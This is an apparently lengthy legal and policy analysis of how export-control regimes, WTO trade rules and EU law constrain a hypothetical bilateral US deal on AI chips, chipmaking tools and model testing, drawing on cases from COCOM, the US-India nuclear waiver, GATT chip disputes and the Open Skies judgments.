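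Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, is the closest thing to a worldwide duty to control exports. It forbids governments to help terrorists and other non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. It also requires every government to have effective export controls on related materials, equipment and technology. In principle, these could include a chip on a national control list if someone could use it to design such a weapon. But the resolution doesn't specify any chips or limit how many one government may license for export to another country. It is also aimed at non-state groups, while the American chip controls are aimed mainly at China's armed forces.

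Neither Article 103 nor Resolution 1540 therefore applies to ordinary trade in AI chips between governments. The Security Council could change this with a binding resolution, which would prevail over any conflicting bilateral chip deal. But China and the United States can each veto such a resolution, and they disagree about whether most existing chip controls should exist.

### How COCOM could stop a sale

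The strictest export-control regime was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to communist countries. They agreed on its framework in 1949, and it began work in January 1950. COCOM had no treaty basis, and the US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that its members had ever put their understanding in writing.

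COCOM could nevertheless block an individual export. Its members kept a common list of embargoed goods. If a French company wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland, the French government had to ask for an exception. Delegates met every week in Paris to consider such requests, and a single objection was enough to refuse one because approval had to be unanimous. In 1977 they refused 31 of the 1,087 requests they considered, and the United States had objected to 30 of those.

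A government that lost in the committee could still go ahead by invoking a "national interest exception". According to a State Department official, governments did this about 12 times in 30 years. More often, they kept awkward cases away from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

American money explains much of the early compliance with COCOM. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Congress passed a law to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, but as of 1979 the government had never used it. The trade overtook the aid in value in 1955, yet COCOM lasted almost four more decades. The Office of Technology Assessment found that West German and French officials complained about American delays but still thought COCOM useful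 for keeping military technology from the Soviet bloc. The Germans expected COCOM to collapse if it became a formal organisation, because other members, notably France, would not acknowledge it publicly. They also thought open debate in national parliaments would make the embargo less effective.

COCOM shows that a regime with no legal force can override a member's decision to export. It did so among allies who faced a common opponent outside the regime.

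### What the Wassenaar Arrangement leaves to each state

After the Cold War, COCOM's members agreed to close it, and it closed on 31 March 1994. They wanted a successor not aimed at the East. Russia and four Central European countries joined the preparations for that successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in September 1995, according to the Arrangement's own history. The 33 founding members approved the basic text in July 1996. RFE/RL (1996) reported in December that the new body, unlike COCOM, could not veto exports.

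The Wassenaar Arrangement's basic text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), makes the decision to allow or refuse a sale "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Members undertake to control everything on the common lists by requiring a licence, but they need not refuse one. If one member refuses a sale, another can approve it. For the more sensitive goods, a member should notify all the others within 60 days of approving a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the previous three years. The government that refused can therefore find out about the approval, but only after the other member has issued the licence.

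The common lists are a minimum, so members can control additional goods, alone or with a partner, and a bilateral deal to do so does not conflict with the Arrangement. Under the basic text, the Arrangement "will not be directed against any state" and will not impede genuine civil trade. These words describe the Arrangement's own purpose and do not limit what members do outside it. China might cite them to object to a bilateral deal, but it is not a member.

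### Russia's veto and the parallel lists

Members decide by consensus, so any of the 42 can block a new entry on the lists. Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) reports that since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used this power to stop new controls on emerging technologies. SIPRI also says that several proposed additions failed because Russia vetoed them. Members keep their discussions confidential, which makes it hard to establish exactly what Russia has blocked.

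The lists are still changing. Kendler told Congress in January 2024 that 31 American proposals had succeeded in three years, including deletions and editorial changes. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members revised the entries for lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment that year and removed underwater lighting systems. The statement mentions neither AI chips nor chipmaking tools. Russia apparently allows many technical updates but blocks some of the controls other members most want.

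Those members have responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. They can copy the technical wording that experts discussed in Wassenaar into their national lists, and SIPRI reports that a growing number of states and the EU have done so. Governments have also coordinated outside the regimes. Kendler told Congress that 38 partners had aligned their controls on Russia with the American ones after the 2022 invasion. Rogowsky (2026) recounts in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan relied on a "mutual understanding" on chipmaking tools in 2023 and did not publish its terms.

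The EU's parallel controls are now law. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) traces them to May 2025, when the member states confirmed that they had accepted commitments outside the regimes' consensus decisions. The Commission used those commitments to add quantum computers and very powerful chips to the EU list that year. The member states accepted more commitments in April 2026, so since 20 November 2026 the list has also covered some less powerful chips designed for data centres and more of the equipment used to make advanced chips. Norway, which is outside the EU, will probably update its own list to match, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

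In early December 2026, Wassenaar still supplied the common base list, but controls on AI chips and the newest tools depended on parallel national and EU lists. Members were due to meet in Vienna that month. Some Western officials have discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), but Russia was still a member at the end of 2025.

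Parallel lists avoid the veto, but a government can leave an informal understanding more quietly than it can ignore a published common list, and suppliers outside the group have not promised anything. The veto makes little difference to bilateral deals, though, because two other members can still agree to apply a new rule on chips themselves if Russia blocks a common one.

### The US-India nuclear deal

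The best-known conflict between a bilateral deal and a soft regime arose over nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is one of the four export-control regimes, and its guidelines, like Wassenaar's, are not legally binding. Governments created it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers and to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India had never joined the treaty and kept its weapons programme closed to inspectors, so it did not qualify.

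In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to open civil nuclear trade between their countries. This went against the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines and American law, which had a similar inspection requirement. In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the president exempt India from that requirement. One condition was that the group first agree by consensus to let its members supply India. The two governments finished negotiating their agreement in 2007, and the IAEA's board approved an inspection agreement with India on 1 August 2008.

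The group discussed an American draft of the waiver later that month but could not agree on it, and RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008) reported that the meeting had failed to lift a 34-year ban. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland wanted tougher conditions, including an end to trade if India tested another weapon. The group met again on 4 September. The next day India's foreign minister publicly reaffirmed the country's policies on disarmament and non-proliferation, and on 6 September the members adopted a text by consensus, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records. WILPF (2008), a women's peace organisation, accused the United States of using "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had opposed the deal.

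The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) lists India's side of the bargain. India had decided to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under IAEA inspection. It had also committed to an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. It would not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it, and it would bring its export controls into line with the group's lists and guidelines. It would also continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to end the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons.

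India had already promised most of this to the United States in 2005, and the group's text only notes steps India had taken "voluntarily". The group added its own conditions. Members may supply only inspected civilian facilities and for peaceful purposes only. They must tell each other about the most sensitive nuclear transfers they approve, and any member can call for consultations if circumstances require.

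The group did not get an automatic end to trade after a nuclear test, an omission that Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) pointed out. The waiver does refer to a guideline under which members consult after events such as a nuclear explosion and may agree to stop supplies, but they would have to reach that agreement at the time.

The waiver applied to sales by every member, not only the United States. France signed a nuclear agreement with India on 30 September 2008, ten days before the United States did. More than fifteen years later, no American company had built a power reactor in India, partly because of a 2010 Indian liability law. India gained more, and its prime minister welcomed the end of the country's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream" in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008).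 India has since joined Wassenaar but not the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China has opposed its membership.

The case is good evidence that a non-binding rule can delay a bilateral deal and affect its terms, even when the most powerful member wants the deal. The United States failed to get the group's permission at the first meeting and had to return with a revised text. However, much of the rule's strength came from the Hyde Act, under which the president could not go ahead without the group's decision. Russia, which had no such law, shipped fuel to the Indian reactors at Tarapur in 2001 under a safety exception. Nearly all the other members had told it the shipment would break its commitments, but the group could do nothing about it.

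The objectors also gave way about two weeks after the August meeting, and the final terms were close to what Washington and Delhi had already negotiated. The exception made the rule harder to defend against others. In 2010 China went ahead with plans to supply two more reactors to Pakistan, which, like India, did not accept full inspections. China argued that an agreement made before it joined the group covered the reactors. Several governments disputed this, but the group did not stop the sale.

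WILPF also argued that the waiver violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is binding. This is doubtful as a general claim, because the treaty requires inspections of nuclear material that members supply to a country like India, and the waiver kept that requirement. Critics have a stronger argument that the waiver conflicts with the treaty's ban on helping other countries make nuclear weapons, because imported fuel could free India's own uranium for bombs. No international court has ruled on either argument.

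A chip deal would face even less resistance in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States had to ask the Nuclear Suppliers Group for an exception because the sales it wanted to make went against one of the group's guidelines. Wassenaar has no guideline against supplying AI chips to a particular type of country, and American law does not make chip licences depend on Wassenaar's approval.

### The example deal under treaties and regimes

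If the example deal uses "intend to", the deal itself cannot conflict with a treaty, but the member state's refusal of a licence because of clause 2 still could. The verdicts below assume that the deal uses "shall".

Clause 1, on the 100,000 chips, remains valid. Wassenaar allows the United States to grant licences, and no treaty prevents it from promising them in advance. A problem could arise if chips ran short and the United States was also bound to give another country priority for the same supply. It would then be in A's position and would have to compensate whichever partner did not receive its chips.

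Clause 2, on chipmaking tools, also does not conflict with the export-control regimes, because the member state may control items that are not on the Wassenaar lists and Russia cannot veto its decision. The member state would break a treaty only if it had promised China, or a third country with a factory in China, to allow the sales. World trade law is the most likely source of such a promise.

Clause 3, on secret test results, conflicts with a treaty only if the member state has already agreed to share the results. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI comes closest to requiring this. Its parties must exchange useful information about AI's effects on human rights and democracy, but only "as appropriate", which probably lets them keep the details of an unreleased model secret. If the member state later joined a treaty with a firm duty to share, it would have to break one promise or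 the other, unless the United States also joined or agreed to change the clause.

Clause 4, on smuggling intelligence, is compatible with Wassenaar if the two governments handle Wassenaar information carefully. Members treat what they tell each other as confidential. The United States and every EU country except Cyprus are members, so the two governments can normally discuss this information, but they should not pass it on to chip companies. If they did, they would lose other members' trust but would not owe compensation. A binding agreement with a third country on classified information is stricter. If Japan told the EU country about a smuggling route under such an agreement, the EU country would usually need Japan's consent before telling the United States.

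## Checking for conflict with world trade rules

The member state in the example deal does have a treaty with China that applies to chipmaking tools, because both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO members have promised not to restrict exports to one another and not to favour one member over another. A preferential chip deal often breaks both promises, and is then lawful only if an exception applies, usually the one for national security. The United States maintains that the WTO may not review its use of that exception, and since December 2019 it has been able to stop any ruling against it from taking effect.

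### Three rules on trade in goods

The rules for goods are in the *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (GATT), which governments first signed in 1947. Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to goods bound for one country must give it "immediately and unconditionally" to like goods bound for every other member. This covers tariffs and export formalities such as licences. Article XI forbids restrictions on exports other than duties, taxes and charges, and it names quotas and export licences as examples. It allows temporary limits to relieve a critical shortage of something essential to the exporting country. Article XIII requires a member that restricts exports of a product to do so in a similar way for all other countries.

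Suppose country S guarantees country A 100,000 AI chips a year and caps country B at 10,000, much as a US rule of January 2025 would have capped many countries. Companies in B want to buy 60,000, so the cap blocks the sale of 50,000 chips. If all three countries are WTO members, several articles apply.

| What S does | Article | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Caps B at 10,000 chips | XI | A quota restricts exports |
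| Caps B but not A | XIII | S restricts exports to one member and not another |
| Guarantees A's licences but not B's | I | A gets an advantage that B does not |
| Caps A and B at 10,000 each | XI, possibly XIII | Equal caps are still quotas, and may not reflect what each country would otherwise buy |
| Taxes chips for B at 25% and chips for A at nothing | I | Article XI allows export taxes, but Article I requires equal rates |

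S cannot avoid these rules just by calling the deal a free-trade agreement, because Article XXIV allows preferences within a free-trade area only if its members remove barriers on substantially all their trade with each other. S could instead ask the other WTO members for a waiver. In 2003 they waived these three articles for governments that banned trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep diamonds from financing wars. Governments in a common chip regime could ask for similar treatment, but WTO members normally grant waivers by consensus, so China could block it.

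### The US-Japan chip deal of 1986

A trade panel, a small group of experts that hears a dispute, has already ruled on a bilateral chip deal. In September 1986, Japan promised the United States it would monitor the costs and export prices of its semiconductors to stop its companies from selling them abroad below cost. The European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, complained that the arrangement restricted supplies and raised prices for European buyers.

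GATT's panel report, *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), describes how Japan's trade ministry repeatedly asked companies not to sell below cost. The ministry required exporters to report their prices, with a fine or up to six months in prison for those who didn't comply, and issued forecasts to guide production. It also began requiring licences for shipments worth more than ¥50,000, down from ¥1 million. Applications almost doubled, and some licences took months.

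Japan argued that its requests to companies were not legally binding and so could not be export restrictions. The panel rejected this because Article XI refers to "measures", not only laws. It held that a non-binding request counts if companies have enough reason to comply and the restriction depends essentially on government action. Both conditions were met. Japanese companies knew that their government had made a promise to Washington and had the data to identify anyone who sold below cost. The panel also treated licensing delays of up to three months as restrictions in themselves. Because it had found a breach of Article XI, it did not decide whether Japan had also broken Article I by monitoring only exports to certain countries.

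Singapore asked the panel to recommend ending the arrangement, but the panel only proposed that Japan change its measures. A Japanese official told the Los Angeles Times (*Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*) that it was "almost impossible" to satisfy both Washington and the Europeans. *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reported Japan's solution, which was to collect prices only after export, abolish the forecasting committee and keep its requests separate from export controls.

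The ruling shows that a government can break trade rules by carrying out a partner's wishes. Japan had to change its practice even though the United States had wanted the deal and Japan's requests were informal. However, the case concerned prices. The Europeans did not challenge Japan's licensing for COCOM, the Cold War embargo group, so the panel did not have to consider national security.

### Online access to models

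When a bank in Brazil uses an American AI model online, the provider is exporting a service rather than a good. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services supplied from one country into another. In *US – Gambling* (2005), WTO judges applied the agreement to betting websites in Antigua that served American customers, and the same reasoning fits an AI model used over the internet.

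Model weights are harder to classify. A drive with weights on it is a good, but WTO members have never settled whether a download is a good or a service. For years they agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (McLoone, 2026) reported in October that this moratorium had lapsed.

Governments have much more freedom to restrict online access to models than to restrict chip exports, because the GATS has no general ban on export restrictions. Its equal-treatment rule, Article II, protects foreign services and their suppliers, not foreign customers. If the United States told its developers to serve country A but not country B, it would not be treating any foreign developer worse than another. A cloud company in country B that resells American models might argue that it had lost business to rivals in country A,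 but that claim is untested.

Article II matters more for the country that buys the service. If A promised the United States that it would admit American models and shut out Chinese ones, China could complain that A had discriminated against Chinese developers. A might be able to rely on an exception, or on an exemption it listed when it joined. Wider duties to open a market apply only to the services each member has listed in its schedule of commitments.

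The two agreements can also overlap. WTO judges held in *EC – Bananas III* (1997) that a single measure may affect trade in both goods and services. A chip control that also cut off a foreign data-centre company's business could therefore lead to claims under both.

### How far the security exception reaches

GATT Article XXI(b) allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or be taken in time of "war or other emergency in international relations". Article XXI(a) lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure harmful to its security.

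*International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints this text beside its counterpart in the GATS, Article XIV *bis*. The services version is almost the same, but it refers to services that provision a military establishment and has no clause on arms. It also requires members to tell the WTO's services council about their security measures as fully as possible.

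The dispute is over how much the words "which it considers" cover. The United States applies them to the whole provision, which makes the exception self-judging. Once a government invokes it, a panel can only note that it has done so. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2021), from a case about Hong Kong, called the decision "inherently political and subjective". Early practice gives this view some support. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licensing discriminated against it. The United States cited security, and GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with three abstentions.

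WTO panels have instead applied "which it considers" mainly to whether an action is necessary. The panels themselves decide whether there is a war or an emergency. The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) reasoned that a list of circumstances would limit nothing if each government could decide alone whether those circumstances existed. It also cited the negotiations of 1947, in which the American delegate warned that too wide an exception "would permit anything under the sun".

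The panels' reading of the text is better, because the American reading gives the list almost no purpose. But the American position is closer to how governments behaved for most of GATT's history, when they rarely asked a panel to examine a security measure.

### What four panels decided

In the Russian case, Ukraine challenged restrictions on its goods crossing Russia to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 clearly met that definition, though ordinary political and economic disputes would not. The panel let Russia define its own essential security interests, provided it did so in good faith, and asked only whether the restrictions could plausibly protect them. Russia won, which the case note *Russia—Measures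 Concerning Traffic in Transit* calls unusual for a government defending itself at the WTO.

*Saudi Arabia – IPRs* (2020) shows that a real emergency does not excuse every breach of trade rules. Saudi Arabia cut relations with Qatar in 2017 and stopped the Qatari broadcaster beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers. It also failed to prosecute beoutQ, which pirated beIN's programmes. The panel accepted that there was an emergency and that a ban on contact with Qataris could protect Saudi security, so it excused the restriction on lawyers. But it found no plausible link between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute beoutQ.

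The United States lost two sets of cases in December 2022. *US – Steel and Aluminium* concerned tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, which Washington had justified partly by global excess production capacity. *US – Origin Marking* concerned a rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China", which the United States adopted after Beijing tightened its control of the territory. The panels found that neither situation was grave enough to be an emergency. In the Hong Kong case, the WTO's panel report (2022) also confirmed that panels may review the listed circumstances. A US spokesman quoted by Semafor said Washington would keep the label and "not cede" its security decisions to the WTO.

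The United States could defend its chip controls more easily than its steel tariffs, because it would not need to prove an emergency if it could show that the controls relate to goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. Kendler's argument to Congress that China deliberately blurs its civilian and defence industries fits this condition well. But panels have said little about how indirect the supply may be. A ban on selling to a Chinese weapons laboratory should be easy to defend, while a cap on all advanced chips for Brazil would be much harder to justify unless Washington had evidence that the chips were likely to reach a hostile army.

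### China's complaint against the chip controls

On 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings, China began case DS615 by requesting consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute. Its request, available in Spanish as the WTO's *Estados Unidos* (2022), challenges the October 2022 US controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools. China argues that the licence requirements restrict exports, contrary to Article XI, and deny it treatment that other members receive, contrary to Article I. It does not invoke Article XIII. Its only claim under the GATS is that the United States administers its rules unfairly.

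China also claims a breach of Article X, which requires members to publish trade rules promptly. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that some of its chips needed a licence with immediate effect, six weeks before it issued the general rule.

China notes in its request that the United States controls about 2,800 items, while the international regimes cover about 1,800. This proves little, because no WTO rule confines members to a common list. China has a better argument in the American export-control statute, which treats keeping US leadership in science and manufacturing as a matter of national security. A panel might take this as evidence that the controls also have a commercial aim. But a mixed motive would not necessarily defeat a security defence, because the panel in the Russian case left governments considerable freedom to define their own security interests.

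The case has not progressed since early 2023. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists it as "Pending", with no panel. The last entries, from February 2023, are US replies to requests from Taiwan and Russia to join the consultations. China could have requested a panel 60 days after requesting consultations. The United States could have refused the first panel request, as it did with Brazil's complaint about tariffs in November 2026, but not a second one.

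China has raised later chip measures in meetings and public statements instead. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that China asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands at the WTO to confirm that they had an understanding on chipmaking tools and to notify the WTO of it. When the United States extended its licence requirement to five more countries in November 2026, China condemned "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). China does not appear to have filed a WTO complaint against that rule by early December.

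Another dispute over the chip supply chain also ended without a ruling. South Korea requested a panel on Japanese export licensing for three chipmaking materials (antidumping.vn, *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries*). It withdrew the complaint in March 2023, when the two governments were repairing relations and Japan agreed to ease the controls.

### How an appeal blocks a ruling

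A panel's report is not binding until WTO members adopt it. Adoption is almost automatic, because only a consensus against the report can prevent it. But if either side appeals, members can't adopt the report until the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, has finished with the case. The Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case and has had too few since December 2019. It now has none, because the United States blocks every appointment.

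A government that loses can therefore appeal to a court with no judges. The members then cannot adopt the report, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate with tariffs or other trade restrictions. Saudi Arabia made such an appeal in 2020, as did the United States in January 2023 over the steel and Hong Kong rulings. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director general, told reporters that such a judgment "goes into the void", according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026).

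The United States says that the Appellate Body invented obligations that governments had never accepted. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), it objects to being bound by rules that Congress has not approved. On 24 November 2026, the United States rejected a proposal from 132 members to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that they had made the proposal 102 times. Members have also discussed making panel reports final, which would stop governments from blocking rulings by appealing them, but the United States would have to agree.

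In 2020, some members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators hear appeals between participants. China and the EU take part, but the United States does not. China could therefore get a binding ruling against the EU over chipmaking tools, but it could get one against the United States only if the United States did not appeal.

### Whether trade law constrains chip deals

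The WTO can still restrain export controls when a ruling is enforceable. In 2014 the United States, the EU and Japan won a case against Chinese export quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum, and China dropped the quotas the next year. The Appellate Body was working then, and China had defended the quotas mainly on environmental grounds, not as security measures.

Other governments can use trade law to argue against US measures today, but mostly cannot use it to force a change. The United States has already kept one measure in place after a panel rejected its security defence, and it can block any new ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. Even before then, losing a WTO case had limited consequences, because a ruling requires a government to change its measures in future but normally gives the winner no compensation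 for past losses.

America's partners have more reason to be careful. The Netherlands and Japan did not name China in their 2023 controls on chipmaking tools, which makes the controls easier to defend as general security measures. A panel would also look at which licences officials refuse, so neutral wording is not enough to settle a case. A partner that can lose an enforceable case has to think about its reasons for the controls and keep evidence for them.

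China has not tested this weakness in the partners' position, even though a case against the EU could end in a binding decision. China itself restricts exports of rare earths and other materials, so it may be reluctant to invite a strict reading of Article XXI. Withholding those materials can also put pressure on a foreign chipmaker much faster than a WTO dispute can.

### The example deal under trade law

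Clause 1, on the 100,000 chips, probably breaks no trade rule today, because ordinary European buyers do not seem to need a licence. If the United States brought back a worldwide licence requirement, the clause would give the member state an advantage over countries such as India, and India could complain under Article I. The complaint would be against the United States, since the member state does nothing wrong by receiving the chips. The United States would cite security and could block an adverse ruling by appealing.

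Clause 2, on chipmaking tools, is the most exposed to challenge. If the member state refuses licences for China but grants them for other destinations, it restricts exports under Article XI and discriminates under Articles I and XIII. Writing "intend to" instead of "shall" would not help, since the 1988 panel looked at what Japan did and not at whether its requests were binding. The member state would need the security exception in Article XXI, which clause 2 makes harder to use. The exception protects a government's own essential security interests, but under clause 2 the member state would copy whatever limits Washington chooses. It should therefore assess each new American limit itself and record how the tools could help China's armed forces, which would give it a reasonable defence. Otherwise China could win, and the EU's participation in the interim appeal arrangement would prevent the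 member state from blocking the ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body.

Clause 3, on testing models, does not conflict with the GATS. A government institute that checks a model for dangers is not trading in it, and the GATS does not require governments to publish test results. But if the member state let tested American models onto its market, refused to test Chinese ones, and kept the Chinese models out because they were untested, China could complain of discrimination under Article II. The member state would then have to show that security or another exception justified the difference.

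## When EU law stops member states from making their own agreements

EU law can remove a member state's power to make a chip deal at all, while world trade law limits what a government may do to carry one out. In November 2002 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against eight governments that had each made an aviation agreement with the United States. Germany's agreement broke EU law even though it required airlines to respect the EU's rules on fares, because only the EU had the power to make promises on that subject. No other existing rule goes as far in removing governments' power to make bilateral deals, and the cases are the closest precedent for member states' separate deals with Washington over chips and AI models.

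### The powers that member states have given up

The main rules are in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Under Article 2, member states may act in a field of exclusive competence only with the EU's authorisation or to carry out EU measures. Article 3(1) lists five such fields (European Union, 2016): the customs union, competition rules for the internal market, monetary policy for the euro countries, the conservation of marine life under the fisheries policy, and the common commercial policy. The common commercial policy, which is the EU's trade policy, matters most for chips.

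Under Article 207, trade policy includes tariffs, trade agreements on goods and services, foreign direct investment and export policy. An agreement falls under trade policy if its main purpose is to promote, facilitate or govern trade with countries outside the EU and it has direct and immediate effects on that trade. A treaty limiting sales of lithography machines would meet this test, while a treaty on joint research into AI safety normally would not. The EU's power over trade policy is exclusive, so a member state cannot make its own trade treaty even about a product on which the EU has no rules.

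Outside those five fields, the EU can gain exclusive power over a particular international agreement. Under Article 3(2), this happens if an EU law provides for the agreement, if the EU needs the agreement to use its internal powers, or if the agreement may "affect common rules or alter their scope". The third ground comes from a case about lorry drivers and has caused the most litigation.

### How common rules remove the power to make treaties

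In 1962 five of the six countries then in the European Economic Community signed a treaty with other European states on the working hours of lorry and bus crews. Too few countries ratified it, and negotiations on a revised version began in 1967. In March 1969 the Community adopted its own regulation on drivers' hours and rest periods. A year later the Council, where national ministers meet, decided that the six governments would finish the negotiations and join the treaty themselves. The European Commission, the Community's executive, sued the Council.

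The case was the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Council of the European Communities* (1971), usually called AETR after the French initials of the lorry treaty. The Council argued that the Community had only the powers its founding treaty gave it, and that the treaty's transport chapter did not mention agreements with outside countries. The Court looked at the chapter's purpose. The chapter required common rules for international transport, including the part of a journey from a non-member country on Community roads. The member governments had also promised not to jeopardise the founding treaty's aims.

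The Court held that once the Community adopts common rules, member states may not, "individually or even collectively", take on obligations towards other countries that affect those rules. Only the Community can then make such agreements. Otherwise, the rules could stop being the same throughout the Community. For example, if the common rule required drivers to rest for eleven hours, one government could promise Switzerland that nine hours would be enough for Swiss drivers.

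The Commission established this rule but lost the case. Most of the work on the lorry treaty was done before the 1969 regulation, and changing negotiators at that stage might have wrecked the talks. The Court let the six governments finish, reasoning that they were acting on the Community's behalf.

Later judgments mostly widened the rule. Geradin's *The external relations of the European Union and its Member States* traces how the Court came to apply it to agreements in an area that EU rules already largely cover, even if the agreement does not contradict them. One reason is that if a state has promised an outside country to apply today's EU rule, the EU cannot change the rule without putting that state in breach. In 2009 the Court found that Greece had broken the rule merely by sending a proposal to the International Maritime Organization, because the proposal could have led to new international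 rules on a subject the EU had regulated.

Much therefore depends on how widely the Court defines the "area". Under a protocol added with the 2009 Lisbon Treaty, when the EU acts in a field it shares with member states, it occupies only the parts its measure governs. Geradin took this to leave states some room to act. But in a 2014 case about broadcasters' rights, the Court held that the protocol does not limit the EU's exclusive power to make agreements, and the Court considered the area as a whole.

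### The Open Skies cases

In 1992 the United States began to offer European governments "open skies" agreements. Each would remove limits on routes and the number of flights between the two countries, let airlines set most of their own fares and make it easier for American and European airlines to form alliances. In 1993 and 1994 the United States pressed as many governments as possible to sign. The Commission wanted to negotiate one agreement for all the member states and asked the Council for permission in 1990, 1992 and 1995. In June 1996 the Council gave it a limited mandate that excluded pricing and access to routes.

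By then several governments had made their own deals, although the Commission had warned them in November 1994 that only a common negotiation would be lawful. The Commission eventually sued eight of them. According to the European Parliament, Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Luxembourg and Sweden had signed open skies agreements, while the United Kingdom had a more restrictive agreement.

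Germany's agreement revised its 1955 treaty with the United States. In the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Germany* (2002), the Commission first argued that the EU had to control all such agreements because separate deals distorted competition. They could draw traffic to one member state at the expense of others, and they let American airlines fly within Europe without meeting every EU requirement. The Court rejected this argument because the EU could have dealt with those problems by legislating on how member states should treat the United States, and it had already created its internal aviation market in 1992 without any agreement with Washington.

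The judges then compared the German commitments with specific EU rules.

| Subject of the commitment or claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| American airlines' fares on routes within the EU | Unlawful | An EU regulation already limited these fares by letting only EU airlines introduce lower ones |
| Computer systems for booking flights | Unlawful | An EU regulation already covered foreign companies that offered or used such systems in the EU |
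| Ownership of the airlines that Germany chose to fly to the US | Unlawful | The US could turn away airlines based in Germany but owned by other EU nationals |
| American airlines' right to carry passengers between Germany and another EU country | Survived | The EU's rules on routes and airline licences covered only EU airlines |
| Take-off and landing slots at airports | Claim failed | The EU had exclusive competence, but the Commission did not identify any German promise about slots |

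Germany pointed out that its agreement required airlines to comply with the EU regulation on fares. The Court called this "praiseworthy" but held that Germany had still broken EU law by making a commitment on the subject without authorisation. This is preemption in the strict sense, because the Commission did not have to show that the agreement conflicted with any EU rule.

The ownership clause failed for a different reason. EU law lets a company from one member state set up in another on the same terms as local companies. Under the agreement, the United States could turn away a Frankfurt-based airline if French investors owned it, but normally had to accept the airline if Germans owned it. Germany argued that the United States would be responsible for any discrimination. The Court replied that the discrimination came from the clause itself, in which Germany had accepted the United States'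 right to discriminate. The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2002), the British case, was about the same kind of clause.

Goeteyn, a Brussels lawyer, wrote after the judgments that the Court had largely rejected the Commission's claim to exclusive power over aviation agreements. That is legally correct, but the Commission's narrower victories still changed how Europe negotiated. The United States wanted agreements that covered fares and booking systems as well as routes, and no member state could now agree to all three alone.

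The Council gave the Commission a full mandate in June 2003. The EU and its member states signed an agreement with the United States in April 2007, and it took effect provisionally on 30 March 2008. The agreement replaced the bilateral ones and let any EU airline fly to the United States from any EU country. Member states had kept applying their own deals in the meantime, and more than thirteen years passed between the Commission's warning and the common agreement.

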